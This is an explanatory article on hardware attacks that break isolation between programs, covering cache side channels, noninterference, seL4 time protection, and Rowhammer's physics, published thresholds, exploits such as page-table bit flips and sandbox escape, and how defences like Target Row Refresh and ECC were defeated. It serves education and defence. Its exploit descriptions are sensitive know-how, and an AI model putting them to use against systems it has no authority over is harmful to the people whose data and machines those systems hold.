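# Hardware attacks that break isolation between programs: Rowhammer, Spectre, side channels and the computers that run AI

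## How computers keep programs apart, and what that relies on

A computer usually runs many programs at once, often belonging to people who have no reason to trust each other. A browser runs code from whatever page its user opens, and a cloud server may hold the work of several companies. Isolation is the guarantee that one program cannot read or change what belongs to another, except through channels the system allows, such as a shared file or a network message. Software sets the rules for what each program may access, and the chips enforce them.

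Hardware attacks exploit how the chip behaves, without changing the rules that keep programs apart. For example, stored charge leaks away, and some reads take longer than others. In a Rowhammer attack, a program flips bits in one row of memory by activating the neighbouring rows very often. Spectre exploits transient execution, the work a processor does ahead of time based on a guess and later discards. Neither attack depends on a mistake in the victim's software.

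A server in a data centre might have a processor, main memory and a graphics chip (GPU). Most large AI models run on GPUs because these chips do thousands of simple calculations in parallel. The cloud company that owns the server might rent one part to a clinic, whose AI model reads patients' scans, and another to a stranger, about whom it knows little more than a credit card number. Several layers of protection separate the two customers.

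### Processes, page tables and virtual machines

A running program is called a process. The clinic has dozens of them, including one that receives scans, one that runs the model and one that writes a log. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs beneath them and has full control of the hardware. To open a file or send a message, a process must make a system call to the kernel, which can deny the request.

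Most of the separation happens in memory. A process uses only virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses with a page table that lists the physical memory the process may use. *Paging*, by Arpaci-Dusseau, works through a small example with 64 bytes of virtual addresses, divided into four pages of 16 bytes. A program asks for address 21, or 010101 in binary. The top two bits (01) give the page number, 1, and the other four (0101) give the position inside the page, 5. If the page table maps page 1 to physical page 7, the processor fetches physical byte 7 × 16 + 5 = 117. Another process can also use address 21, but its own table leads to a different byte. The stranger's program cannot address the clinic's memory if no entry in its page table leads there.

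The operating system builds and edits the page table, and the hardware uses it on every memory access, according to lecture notes from the University of San Francisco (2026). The table itself sits in physical memory, and a register in the processor holds its location, according to course material from the University of Virginia. The record of which program may use which memory is therefore stored as bits in the same kind of chip as other data. An attacker who could change the right bit would gain access to a page that the kernel never granted.

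The clinic and the stranger each rent a virtual machine, an imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system, so they do not share a kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs these machines side by side. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, describes the hypervisor as coordinating two kernels, one on the host and one inside a hardware-enforced virtual machine. The inner kernel edits its own page tables, but the addresses it treats as physical go through a second table that only the hypervisor can edit.

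A sandbox is a tighter enclosure around a single program. gVisor intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary process, so the program has little direct contact with the real kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* offers this alongside "microVMs", lightweight virtual machines that each have a full Linux kernel. Both reduce the amount of software that hostile code can reach, but they do much less to prevent attacks that exploit the chip underneath. gVisor's *Security Model* acknowledges that any code on a machine may be able to exploit hardware side channels, whether or not it is sandboxed or virtualized.

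A GPU needs a separate barrier because it can fetch data from main memory directly, without going through the processor and its page tables. Otherwise, a GPU under the stranger's control could copy the clinic's records. The IOMMU prevents this by limiting which parts of main memory a device can reach, much as a page table does for a program. According to *VFIO*, in the Linux kernel documentation, virtual machines often get direct control of a device when their owners want the highest performance, and the IOMMU restricts the memory that device can reach. A GPU also has its own memory, mounted close to it, which the IOMMU does not protect.

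### Leaking capacitors and small fast copies

Main memory consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in a grid, with thousands in each row. To read even one byte, the memory chip activates the whole row, connecting every capacitor in it to circuits that sense the faint charge, amplify it and write it back. The charge also leaks away and may be too weak to read within a fraction of a second, so the memory system refreshes every row on a fixed schedule, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds.

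Data in DRAM survives only because the chip recharges its memory cells in time. The rows of cells are close enough to disturb each other electrically, and page tables don't record which rows are neighbours. A row holding the clinic's data may therefore be next to one that the stranger can read as often as they like.

A read from DRAM can take a few hundred ticks of the processor's clock, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories on the chip itself. A read from the nearest cache takes only a handful of ticks. Each processor core has small caches of its own, and the cores usually share a larger one. Caches fill up quickly, and each block of main memory (typically 64 bytes) can go into only a few places in a cache. When two programs use blocks that compete for the same place, one program's data pushes out the other's.

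A chip's manual defines the architectural state, which is the contents of memory and of the registers (the processor's own few storage slots), and what each instruction does to it. The manual leaves out the microarchitectural state, which affects speed and includes caches and branch predictors, the circuits that guess which instruction comes next. This omission lets manufacturers redesign these parts without breaking old programs. But the parts are useful only if they make programs run faster, so a program can sense their contents by measuring how fast it runs, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) points out.

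### What isolation has to guarantee

Isolation protects the integrity and confidentiality of data. The research group Trustworthy Systems at UNSW Sydney defines integrity as the property that nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality as the property that nobody can read it without permission. Isolation in this sense does not include availability, so a stranger who drastically slows the clinic's model by using too much memory has not broken isolation.

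Information can escape without anyone reading data they lack permission to read. This concern goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data on to the service's owner. Access rules alone cannot ensure this, because the service has to read the data to do its job. A customer who gets wrong answers can use them as evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

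Some of the escape routes on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file or sending a message. Others are less obvious, such as encoding data in the service's bill. The service could also send bits one at a time by opening and closing a file that its owner's program also tries to open. Or it could vary the load it puts on the machine, and another program running at the same time could recover the message by measuring the machine's performance. This last route is noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable encoding would get the message through as long as the effect was not zero. He called routes like this covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all".

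Lampson proposed listing every channel and having the kernel make the program's use of each match what the customer had specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk traffic. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list them all. Two years later, Steven Lipner examined the timing channels more closely. Closing them would require giving each program a clock that depended only on its own activity, which Lipner expected to cause an unreasonable loss of performance, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

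A precise definition of leaking nothing came from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They called it noninterference. Let *p* be everything the outsider is entitled to know or control, let *s* and *s′* be any two values of the secret, and let *O* be everything the outsider observes while the system runs. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every *p*, *s* and *s′*,

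*O*(*p*, *s*) = *O*(*p*, *s′*)

Changing the secret must not change what the stranger observes. If the stranger sees exactly the same thing whether or not a scan shows a tumour, they cannot tell which is true. Integrity is the same requirement with the roles swapped, so nothing the stranger does may change the clinic's data. These rules are too strict for many useful programs, since even a login page has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords. Practical versions therefore name the information flows that the system permits and forbid the rest.

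Everything depends on what *O* includes. Suppose the clinic's program reads block A of its memory when a scan shows a tumour and block B when it does not. The stranger owns two blocks, X and Y, which occupy the places in the shared cache that A and B will need. After the clinic's program runs, the stranger reads X and Y and times each read.

| What the stranger observes | Scan shows a tumour | Scan shows no tumour |
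|---|---|---|
| Own registers and memory contents | unchanged | unchanged |
| Time to read X | long | short |
| Time to read Y | short | long |

If *O* covers only architectural state, the two columns agree and the system satisfies noninterference. If *O* also includes time, the columns differ and the stranger learns the diagnosis, even though the page tables still work correctly.

The best evidence for this gap comes from seL4, a small kernel whose security its developers have proved mathematically. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves a form of noninterference for the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C code. If two states of the machine look identical to a given partition (a walled-off group of programs) and to everything allowed to send it information, they must still look identical to that partition after any number of steps. The proof assumes that every program on the machine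 is malicious and that all of them work together.

It also assumes that the hardware is correct and that no device accesses memory directly, and it leaves out fine-grained timing. Murray and colleagues describe one timing leak. The kernel gives each partition a fixed slice of time, but a partition that makes a system call just before its slice ends can overrun, so the next partition starts late. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. One is that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case."

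Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that the operating system should close the timing gap as well, and built a version of seL4 to attempt this. When a core switches from one customer to another, the kernel wipes the caches and predictors inside the core. It divides the larger shared cache between customers by giving each one only memory that maps to its own part of that cache. Wiping a cache takes longer when there is more data to write back, so the duration would leak information. To prevent this, the kernel makes every switch take as long as the worst case. The overhead was low, which was better than Lipner had forecast.

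Ge and colleagues found that the chips were the obstacle, because mainstream x86 and Arm processors, which run most servers and phones, held state that no available instruction could reset. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) concluded that the processor manual doesn't guarantee enough for security, and that manufacturers need to guarantee that software can divide or reset every shared part that affects timing. Researchers at ETH Zürich have since added such a reset instruction to an open-source processor core, which increased the silicon it took up by 0.4%. Buckley and colleagues then worked on a proof for a kernel that uses the instruction, but only for a machine with one core, whereas a cloud server has dozens.

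Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* still describes complete protection as impossible on present hardware. The proof of time protection is also unfinished. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) reported that the original plan for extending the seL4 proofs had caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs, not counting those the team had already repaired. The team still had to prove that two customers can communicate without opening a timing channel.

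### Leaks, faults and ordinary bugs

The clinic's program in the table leaked its secret through a side channel, a physical or timing effect that unintentionally reveals a victim's information. A covert channel uses the same kind of effect deliberately, to pass data between two parties that are forbidden to communicate. It needs a sender on the inside, such as a rigged software library that the clinic installed along with its model. Ge and colleagues treat covert channels as the worst case because, with both ends cooperating, they carry as much data as the effect allows. Spectre made a sender much easier to obtain, because the attacker can make the victim's own legitimate code act briefly as one.

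A fault attack makes the hardware store or compute a wrong value. This first breaks integrity, because memory now returns something that no program wrote there. It can then break confidentiality too. If the wrong value is in a page table entry, the attacker may be able to read whichever page that entry now points to.

Ordinary software bugs, by contrast, are mistakes in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines removes them. One example is a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. The seL4 proofs rule out buffer overflows and several other classes of bug. But seL4's developers accept that their predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, and Rowhammer lets an attacker change bits deliberately, so an attack can succeed even if the victim's code is correct. Encryption software that takes longer for some keys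 than for others is a border case. Its running time leaks information about the key, but the cause is in the program, and Buckley and colleagues think it unreasonable to blame the operating system.

### Four attackers

How much each of these effects matters depends on what access the attacker has. The weakest attacker is unprivileged, able only to run an ordinary program on the machine without special rights. A script in a web page has close to the same access. An ordinary program can still read its own memory any number of times and time each read, which is all the stranger in the table did.

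The stranger in the example is a co-tenant, another customer whose work runs on the same physical chip. A co-tenant controls a whole virtual machine, including the kernel inside it, but must be running on the same server as the victim. Ge and colleagues argue that covert channels hardly matter in this setting, because an accomplice inside the clinic's virtual machine could send the data out over the network. Side channels do matter, and the cloud company could end many of them by giving each customer a separate processor, but its business depends on sharing processors. A partial measure is to avoid running two customers' programs on the same core at the same time. Many processors can run two programs on one core at once (hyperthreading), which Heiser and colleagues call "fundamentally insecure" when the programs belong to different customers.

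A host attacker controls the operating system or hypervisor beneath the victim. This could be the cloud company itself, a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Page tables don't protect the clinic from this attacker, who can edit them. The host attacker also decides when the victim runs and what runs beside it, and can use that control to get cleaner measurements than a co-tenant could. Trusted execution environments are designed to defend against this attacker. They are protected areas whose contents are meant to stay hidden even from the machine's operator.

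The physical attacker can touch the machine, probe it or attach devices to it. They can measure its power draw, heat, radio emissions or sound, and tamper with the wires between processor and memory. The seL4 proofs do not cover this attacker, because Murray and colleagues assume a physically secured machine with trusted hardware. Physical access does not automatically include the other attackers' powers. A thief who steals the server may have no password for it, though the cloud company's own technicians may have both a password and physical access.

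## Flipping bits in main memory: Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a fault attack that flips bits in DRAM by activating neighbouring rows very often. Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that memory cells can disturb each other, and they tested for this before selling chips. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that vulnerable chips were reaching customers anyway. These chips broke two rules that all software relies on: a read should change nothing, and a write should change only the address it names.

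### How activating a row disturbs its neighbours

Each capacitor in a DRAM chip is connected to a transistor that acts as a switch. A wire called the wordline runs along each row and controls its switches. Another wire, the bitline, runs down each column to a sense amplifier, the circuit that reads the charge. Activating a row raises the voltage on its wordline, which turns on every switch in the row. The voltage drops when the memory closes that row to open another.

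Each rise and fall of a wordline's voltage slightly disturbs the neighboring rows. It shifts the voltage on the next wordline, so switches that should be fully off let a little charge through. Defects in the silicon, called traps, also catch electrons while the aggressor row's wordline is high and release them when it drops, and some of these electrons drift into cells in the victim row. A single activation moves far too little charge to matter, but many thousands can move enough to make a cell read wrongly. A refresh prevents this if it comes in time, but one that comes too late restores the wrong value at full strength.

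Denser chips are more vulnerable to Rowhammer because their cells are closer together and each holds less charge, so a smaller disturbance can flip a bit. Manufacturing also varies more at small sizes, which produces more unusually weak cells.

Kim and colleagues confirmed that repeatedly opening and closing rows caused the flips. When a program alternated between two rows in the same bank (a grid of cells that can have only one row open at a time), the memory had to keep opening and closing them, and bits flipped. When the program read a single row just as often, the row stayed open and no bits flipped.

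### How many activations it takes

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules, the sticks of chips that plug into a computer, from three major manufacturers. Bits flipped in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the worst cases, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. Most flips were in the rows directly beside the aggressor row. An ordinary program on an Intel machine flipped nearly 23,000 bits in one 2-gigabyte module, but only 59 when the same module was in a slower AMD machine.

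An attacker has to cause enough disturbance before the next refresh. The modules in these tests used DDR3, the memory standard of the time, with the usual refresh window of 64 milliseconds. The test equipment activated a row every 55 nanoseconds, and 8,192 refresh commands took up 160 nanoseconds each. The number of activations that fit in one window is therefore

(64 ms − 8,192 × 160 ns) ÷ 55 ns ≈ 1.14 million

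As few as 139,000 activations flipped a bit, about an eighth of the number that fit between refreshes, so the attacker needs less than 8 milliseconds. The 139,000 figure comes from one bank of one module. The other two modules measured this way needed 155,000 and 284,000, and Kim and colleagues had picked all three because they were especially prone to errors.

The threshold has since fallen. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that bits in chips made between 2018 and 2020 can flip after a tenth as many activations as in chips from 2012 and 2013. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports a minimum of about 12,300 activations on a graphics card, close to published values for DDR4, the standard that followed DDR3. For the latest DDR5 chips, *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) gives a threshold of around 500, but describes it as speculation.

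DDR5 also halves the refresh window to 32 milliseconds, according to *PVAC* (2026). Refreshes take up part of that window, but the rest is still long enough for about 590,000 activations at 50 nanoseconds each. If the threshold really were 500, an attacker could reach it in 25 microseconds, and ordinary programs would often cross it by accident.

### Holding a row open, and disturbing whole columns

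*RowPress* (2023) showed that keeping a row open for longer also flips bits in its neighbours, with far fewer activations, so counting activations alone can underestimate the risk. The tests covered 164 chips from all three major manufacturers. A program using RowPress also flipped bits on a real machine whose memory had built-in Rowhammer protection, where conventional Rowhammer could not.

*A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared Rowhammer and RowPress over four seconds without refresh at 85 °C. The Rowhammer test used 80 million short activations. The RowPress test used only 56,800, each lasting about 70 microseconds, but also produced a strong peak of bit flips in the nearest rows. Newer chips are more vulnerable to RowPress too, with every row susceptible, compared with about 60% in older chips from the same manufacturer,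 according to *ColumnKeeper* (2026).

The threshold also depends on the pattern of access. In *ScaleDisturb*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept the two rows beside a victim open for unequal times, with the same total as in RowPress, and lowered a module's threshold by 16% on average and by as much as 52%. A published threshold is therefore only the lowest anyone has found so far, and a defence set to it can fail against a new pattern.

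ColumnDisturb works through the bitlines instead of the wordlines. Activating a row drives the bitlines that cross it to a high or low voltage, which makes other cells on those bitlines leak faster. Yüksel and colleagues found that one aggressor row could affect up to 3,072 rows at once, most of them far from it. The effect is weak for now, since most flips took longer than a normal refresh window to appear, but a few cells in one module flipped within 63.6 milliseconds, just inside that window. The first flip came up to five times sooner in newer chips than in older ones.

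### What the physical models leave unexplained

No one can yet calculate how many activations a design will tolerate, because the physics is not completely understood. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) compared simulations of individual cells with tests on 96 DDR4 chips and found that the results did not match. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, published in July 2026, resolved much of the discrepancy with new simulations.

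Hammering the two wordlines beside a victim cell has opposite effects. One wordline controls a cell that shares a strip of silicon with the victim, and hammering it pushes electrons into the victim, turning a stored 1 into a 0. The other only passes by the victim, and hammering it pulls electrons out, turning a 0 into a 1. Tests on real chips match this almost perfectly. They also revise the 2014 conclusion by Kim and colleagues that only charged cells flip.

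Earlier models wrongly predicted that 0-to-1 flips would be suppressed when a program hammered the rows on both sides of a cell. Real chips show flips in both directions, and the 0-to-1 flips come first. The July study proposes that the direction in which each cell flips depends on where its trap lies. Consistent with this explanation, at most about 7% of the vulnerable positions in any module flipped both ways.

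The models also predicted that holding a row open slightly longer would make some flips harder to cause, because two opposing leaks would partly cancel. In real chips, flips only became easier to cause. The new simulations reproduce this if the density of a second kind of trap is assumed to be low, so the explanation is plausible but depends on a quantity chosen to fit the observations.

Researchers do not yet know why 1-to-0 flips outnumber 0-to-1 flips after heavy hammering. The July study infers that manufacturing leaves more traps on the side with the shared silicon, though nobody has directly compared the two sides. In November, Bai and colleagues proposed instead that as a cell storing 0 gains voltage, each further activation adds less, whereas a cell storing 1 keeps losing charge at nearly the same rate. Their account of the traps is a working hypothesis.

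The July study leaves ColumnDisturb to later work, and its simulations simplify by holding the bitline at half voltage. Bai and colleagues argue that this can misrepresent leakage, because the sense amplifier drives the bitline to full voltage or to zero whenever a row is open. In their measurements, a charged cell's switch leaked about nine times as much with the bitline held low as at half voltage. This fits the pattern of ColumnDisturb flips, which changes abruptly where the bitlines end. But neither study explains why a row's threshold changes over time or offers a tested model for predicting when a particular chip will fail. Manufacturers and researchers still have to find thresholds by hammering real chips.

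### From one wrong bit to control of the machine

Kim and colleagues suspected that an attacker could use these flips to take over a computer, but left such an attack for future research. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) carried one out the following year and described it on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. Their program started as an ordinary Linux process and gained the ability to read and write all of the machine's physical memory.

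The attack targeted the page table. In the small example from the previous section, the table maps a program's page 1 to physical page 7, which is 111 in binary. If the last bit flips, the entry becomes 110, so page 1 now leads to physical page 6. Virtual address 21, which led to physical byte 117, now leads to byte 6 × 16 + 5 = 101. The program can read whatever is in physical page 6, and can change it if the entry permits writing.

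Access to one arbitrary page might not be very useful, but if physical page 6 holds one of the program's own page tables, the program can write new entries in it that point to any page in the machine, including the kernel's. Seaborn and Dullien made this more likely by getting the kernel to fill most of memory with page tables for their program. Some flips are still useless because, for example, flipping the highest bit of the page number makes the entry point to memory that the machine doesn't have.

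The kernel's checks don't run when the bit flips, because the capacitor leaks without a system call or an edit by the kernel. The processor still checks each memory access, but against a page table that now lists the wrong page as permitted. Goswami, Akram and colleagues (2026) point out in *HammerSim* that the flip also raises no hardware interrupt, so the operating system doesn't detect the damaged data until it uses or verifies it.

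Seaborn and Dullien's second attack escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox that inspected a program's machine code before running it and rejected unsafe instructions. The attack flipped bits in code that had already passed inspection, and 13% of the possible flips in the targeted instructions made an escape possible. Seaborn and Dullien wrote that Native Client relied on the assumption that "memory locations don't change without being written to".

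### Browser scripts, virtual machines and plug-in devices

The first attacks needed a program running directly on the processor, with access to an instruction that removes data from the cache. Without that instruction, repeated reads would come from the cache and never reach DRAM. Google blocked it in Native Client, but a few months later Gruss and colleagues released Rowhammer.js, a script that ran in Firefox and used ordinary memory accesses to push data out of the cache instead. The script showed that an attacker might only need to get someone to open a web page.

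Cloud customers were also exposed. *TRRespass* (2020) cites seven papers on using Rowhammer to break isolation in the cloud, along with others on phones, browsers and servers reached over a network. A hypervisor adds an extra page table, but this doesn't stop the stranger from disturbing the clinic's rows, because the stranger doesn't need an address for them. The table is also stored in DRAM, so its own bits could be flipped.

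Some of the network attacks work through the network card, which reads and writes main memory itself. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) extended this to devices connected through PCIe, the standard link for cards inside a computer, or through Thunderbolt, which carries PCIe over a cable. An attacker could therefore attack a laptop by plugging a device into its Thunderbolt port, without opening the case or running any code on the laptop.

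An off-the-shelf device flipped bits on two computers with DDR3 memory. It sent a request every 117 nanoseconds, or about 547,000 in a refresh window, well above the threshold that Kim and colleagues had measured. The same device failed on DDR4, where the attack needed at least eight aggressor rows to get past the memory's defence, Target Row Refresh (TRR). Dumitru and colleagues then built a custom device with precise timing, which flipped bits in DDR4 through both a PCIe slot and a Thunderbolt port.

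A device can flip bits in memory that the IOMMU blocks it from using by hammering only memory it is allowed to use. Dumitru and colleagues say only that this could get around the IOMMU "in principle", and they ran their first tests with it switched off. However, they say that Throwhammer, an earlier attack through network cards, can bypass it.

### What an attacker still needs

Seaborn and Dullien's results partly support the objection that these attacks need familiar hardware, a convenient arrangement of memory and plenty of time. They saw bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, a sample they considered too small to be representative. The program they used to take over Linux ran outside any sandbox on a lightly loaded machine, and they warned that attacking a busy one might take more work.

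Knowing the hardware has become more important in some ways. On the DDR3 laptops, Seaborn and Dullien found flips by choosing addresses at random, without knowing which rows were neighbours. On DDR4, Goswami and colleagues found that hammering both sides of a victim row, which requires knowing the layout, made a flip about 2,500 times as likely as hammering one side. *Thunderhammer* needed patterns tuned to the particular machine. An attacker could learn much of this in advance by buying or renting the same model, but would have to search for weak cells on each machine because they differ from module to module.

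Flips recur in the same places, which makes memory layout less of an obstacle than it first appears. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, describe the locations of flips as "consistently predictable". When Goswami and colleagues repeated a test 1,000 times, the number of different cells that flipped levelled off, as it would if only a limited set were weak. An attacker can therefore look for a useful weak cell in their own memory, then release the page containing it and try to get the system to put something valuable there. Seaborn and Dullien did this with page tables.

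The time needed to produce a flip varies a lot. Hammering one of the laptops produced a flip in under five minutes. After an update to its built-in software, which Seaborn and Dullien believe raised the refresh rate, the first flips took almost 40 minutes. Falling thresholds shorten each attempt, but an attacker still has to search for a useful cell.

Laboratory thresholds also make attacks look easier than they are on a working computer. Wang and colleagues switched off refresh, which disabled TRR, and chose modules without error-correcting code (ECC), so they measured the weakness of the chip itself. An attacker has to deal with whatever protection the machine has, so the team also ran their pattern as an ordinary program on a DDR4 machine with its protection active. It still flipped bits, in some cases where RowPress could not. ECC can make a vulnerable machine look safe. Seaborn and Dullien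 saw no flips on the desktop computers they tried, but those had ECC memory, which may have hidden them.

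## Memory defences and how they were defeated

Defences against Rowhammer either refresh a victim row before its bits flip or repair the bits afterwards. Each relies on an assumption about the attack, such as how many rows it uses or how many bits it flips at once. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on real machines that violate most of these assumptions.

### Refreshing everything more often

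The simplest defence is to refresh every row more often, so that an attacker runs out of time before reaching the threshold. This doesn't depend on the access pattern or require knowing which rows are under attack. It delayed the bit flips on Seaborn and Dullien's updated laptop but didn't prevent them.

The cost is that memory can't serve the processor while it refreshes. According to *PVAC*, a DDR5 refresh command takes 295 nanoseconds and one is due every 3.9 microseconds, so refreshing already uses about 7.6% of the time. If the system refreshes *r* times as often, the number of 50-nanosecond activations that fit between two refreshes of the same row is

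(32 ms ÷ *r*) × (1 − 0.076*r*) ÷ 50 ns

Tripling the refresh rate reduces the number of activations possible between refreshes from 590,000 to about 165,000, still far above the 12,300 that flipped a bit in *GPUHammer*. To get below 12,300, the system would have to refresh more than ten times as often as normal, and the memory would spend about 80% of its time refreshing. Faster refresh can make an attack slower or less reliable, but at current thresholds it can't rule one out.

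### Target Row Refresh and its missing counters

Target Row Refresh (TRR), which manufacturers introduced with DDR4, refreshes only the rows at risk, so it depends on the chip identifying them correctly. The chip monitors activations to find likely aggressor rows, then uses part of an ordinary refresh command to recharge their neighbours.

Counting the activations of every row would identify aggressors, but a typical 16-gigabyte DDR4 module has 32 banks of 65,536 rows each, so this would take more than two million counters. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 48 hardware defences, that computer scientists had already studied this problem as the search for "heavy hitters", the items that appear most often in a long sequence. Streaming algorithms can find them by reading the sequence once, with little memory. Network operators use such algorithms to find the addresses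 that are flooding a server with requests.

A chip doesn't need a counter for every row, because only a few rows can be activated often enough to be dangerous. If a bank allows *W* activations per refresh window and a row becomes dangerous after *T* activations, at most *W* ÷ *T* rows can become dangerous in that window. With *W* at 590,000 and *T* at 12,300, that is 47 rows per bank.

The Misra-Gries algorithm finds frequently activated rows with a small table of *k* counters. When a row in the table is activated, its counter goes up by one. A row outside the table takes over a free counter if there is one. Otherwise, every counter goes down by one and the new row is not recorded. Each reduction cancels *k* + 1 activations, one for each counter and one for the new row. In *W* activations there can therefore be at most *W* ÷ (*k* + 1) reductions, and no row's count can be too low by more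 than that. With 95 counters, the error is at most 6,146, so a chip that refreshed the neighbours of any row whose counter reached 6,000 would always act before the row reached 12,300 activations. A real design has to be stricter, because two aggressors can share a victim. Graphene, one of the designs in the survey, uses this algorithm and guarantees protection up to a stated threshold.

Lower thresholds require more counters. At a threshold of 500 activations, up to 1,180 rows per bank could be dangerous. Manufacturers used far less hardware than the problem requires and kept their designs secret.

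Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, worked out how TRR operated in 30 DDR4 server modules from SK Hynix. They switched off refresh and looked for rows that lost their data after a predictable time. They wrote to such a row, waited half that time, activated its neighbours, sent one refresh command and waited the other half. If the data survived, TRR must have refreshed the row. They found that TRR tracked only one suspected aggressor per bank at a time. Up to about 170 activations fit between refresh commands, and only every second or fourth command could protect a suspected victim.

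An attacker can overwhelm such a small tracker by activating extra rows as decoys. *TRRespass* (2020) activated many rows, so the chip used its few protective refreshes in response to some of them while others kept disturbing their victim rows. *Blacksmith* (2021) varied how often and when it activated each row, and used automated trial and error to find combinations that the tracker missed.

Decoys work this well only if the tracker can be steered towards them. Suppose instead that the chip picks one of the last *w* activations completely at random and refreshes that row's neighbours. An aggressor responsible for *a* of those activations escapes with probability 1 − *a*/*w*. To reach the threshold it must escape *T*/*a* times in a row, which has probability

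(1 − *a*/*w*)^(*T*/*a*) ≤ e^(−*T*/*w*)

The limit on the right doesn't depend on *a*, so adding decoys can't raise the attacker's chances above it. With *w* at 336 and the threshold *T* at 12,300, the limit is about 1 in 10^16. With *T* at 500, it is about 23%, so even fair sampling would need more frequent protective refreshes.

Reservoir sampling, an algorithm from 1962, makes this kind of fair choice with a single slot of storage. But Kamadan and colleagues found that the sampling was biased in 24 of the 30 modules. The same 24 produced bit flips in a server with its error correction switched off, while the other six did so only on special test equipment. Kim, Baek and colleagues observe that defences combining counters with sampling have mostly been supported only by test results, and that new attack patterns have often broken them.

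TRR can also contribute to the damage, because refreshing a row activates it and slightly disturbs the rows on either side. Half-Double, which The Hacker News (2025) lists among the attacks that defeated TRR, uses this effect to reach a victim two rows away from the aggressor.

### When the processor gets in the way

On recent Intel processors, the usual attacks on DDR4 began to fail for reasons unrelated to TRR. *ρHammer* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four desktop designs and found that ordinary reads no longer activated rows fast enough on the two newest, Alder Lake and Raptor Lake. Those processors also use a more complicated rule to assign addresses to banks and rows, so no existing tool could work out their memory layout.

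ρHammer replaces ordinary reads with prefetches, instructions that ask for data in advance without making the processor wait for it. It flipped 2,291 bits a minute on Raptor Lake and 995 on Alder Lake, where the older method managed none. On Comet Lake, an earlier design, it was 112 times as fast as the older method. It also recovered the memory layout in under ten seconds, although that step needs administrator rights, so an attacker would do it beforehand on a machine of the same model.

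The protection on the newer processors was therefore largely accidental. Intel had not intended to limit how fast a program could activate rows, and a program could avoid the limit by using a different instruction. The seven modules tested came from all three major manufacturers, and the newest dated from January 2024.

### Repairing flips with error-correcting code

Error-correcting code (ECC) tries to repair bits after they flip. Server memory carries 72 bits at a time instead of 64. The extra eight are check bits, which the memory controller (the part of the processor that sends commands to memory) calculates from the data. ECC is designed for rare, scattered errors, such as those caused by a stray particle hitting a chip.

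A small code shows where this fails. Take the four data bits 1011 and place them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word. The other positions hold check bits, chosen so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Check A covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check B covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check C covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- The overall check covers all eight positions.

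The stored word is 01100110. When the controller reads the word back, it adds 1 if check A fails, 2 if B fails and 4 if C fails. If only one bit has flipped, the total is that bit's position, or zero for position 8. The overall check shows whether the number of flips is odd or even.

| Flipped positions | Word read back | Total from A, B and C | Overall check | Result | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
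| none | 01100110 | 0 | passes | no error | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 + 4 = 5 | fails | position 5 repaired | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | 1 + 2 = 3 | passes | error reported | none |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 01101000 | 4 | fails | position 4 "repaired" | 1100 |

The controller corrects a single flip. Two flips make some checks fail while the overall check passes, which can't happen with a single flip, so the controller reports an error it can't repair. Three flips give the same check results as a single flip in position 4, so the controller changes that bit, which was correct, and returns 1100 as valid data.

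This code has a distance of four, meaning that any two valid words differ in at least four bits. Three flips can leave a word one bit away from the wrong valid word, and four can turn one valid word into another without failing any check. Rowhammer can cause these errors because it flips several weak cells in the same row during one attack.

Attackers still have to avoid errors that ECC detects but can't repair, because these typically crash the server. ECCploit, the first successful attack on ECC memory, did this on servers with DDR3 by using a timing side channel. Repairing a single flipped bit makes a read measurably slower, so the attacker could find weak cells one at a time, then flip several together only after finding enough in the right positions to avoid detection.

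Those servers had no TRR. Kamadan and colleagues attacked Intel DDR4 servers that had both defences in their default settings. They recorded the signals between processor and memory to work out Intel's error-correcting code. This code also has a distance of four, but it is designed to repair several wrong bits if they all come from one memory chip. Two flips in different chips can then look like damage to a third chip, and the controller changes correct bits in that chip. An attacker may therefore need only two flips, instead of the three needed for the small code above.

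The team took about two and a half hours to find suitable cells and change data without crashing the server. Using a program with no special rights, they altered an RSA public key, which a computer uses to check digital signatures. Such a key is secure because it contains a very large number that is hard to factor. Flipping a bit produces a different number that may be much easier to factor. The server then accepted signatures that the owner of the original key had never made.

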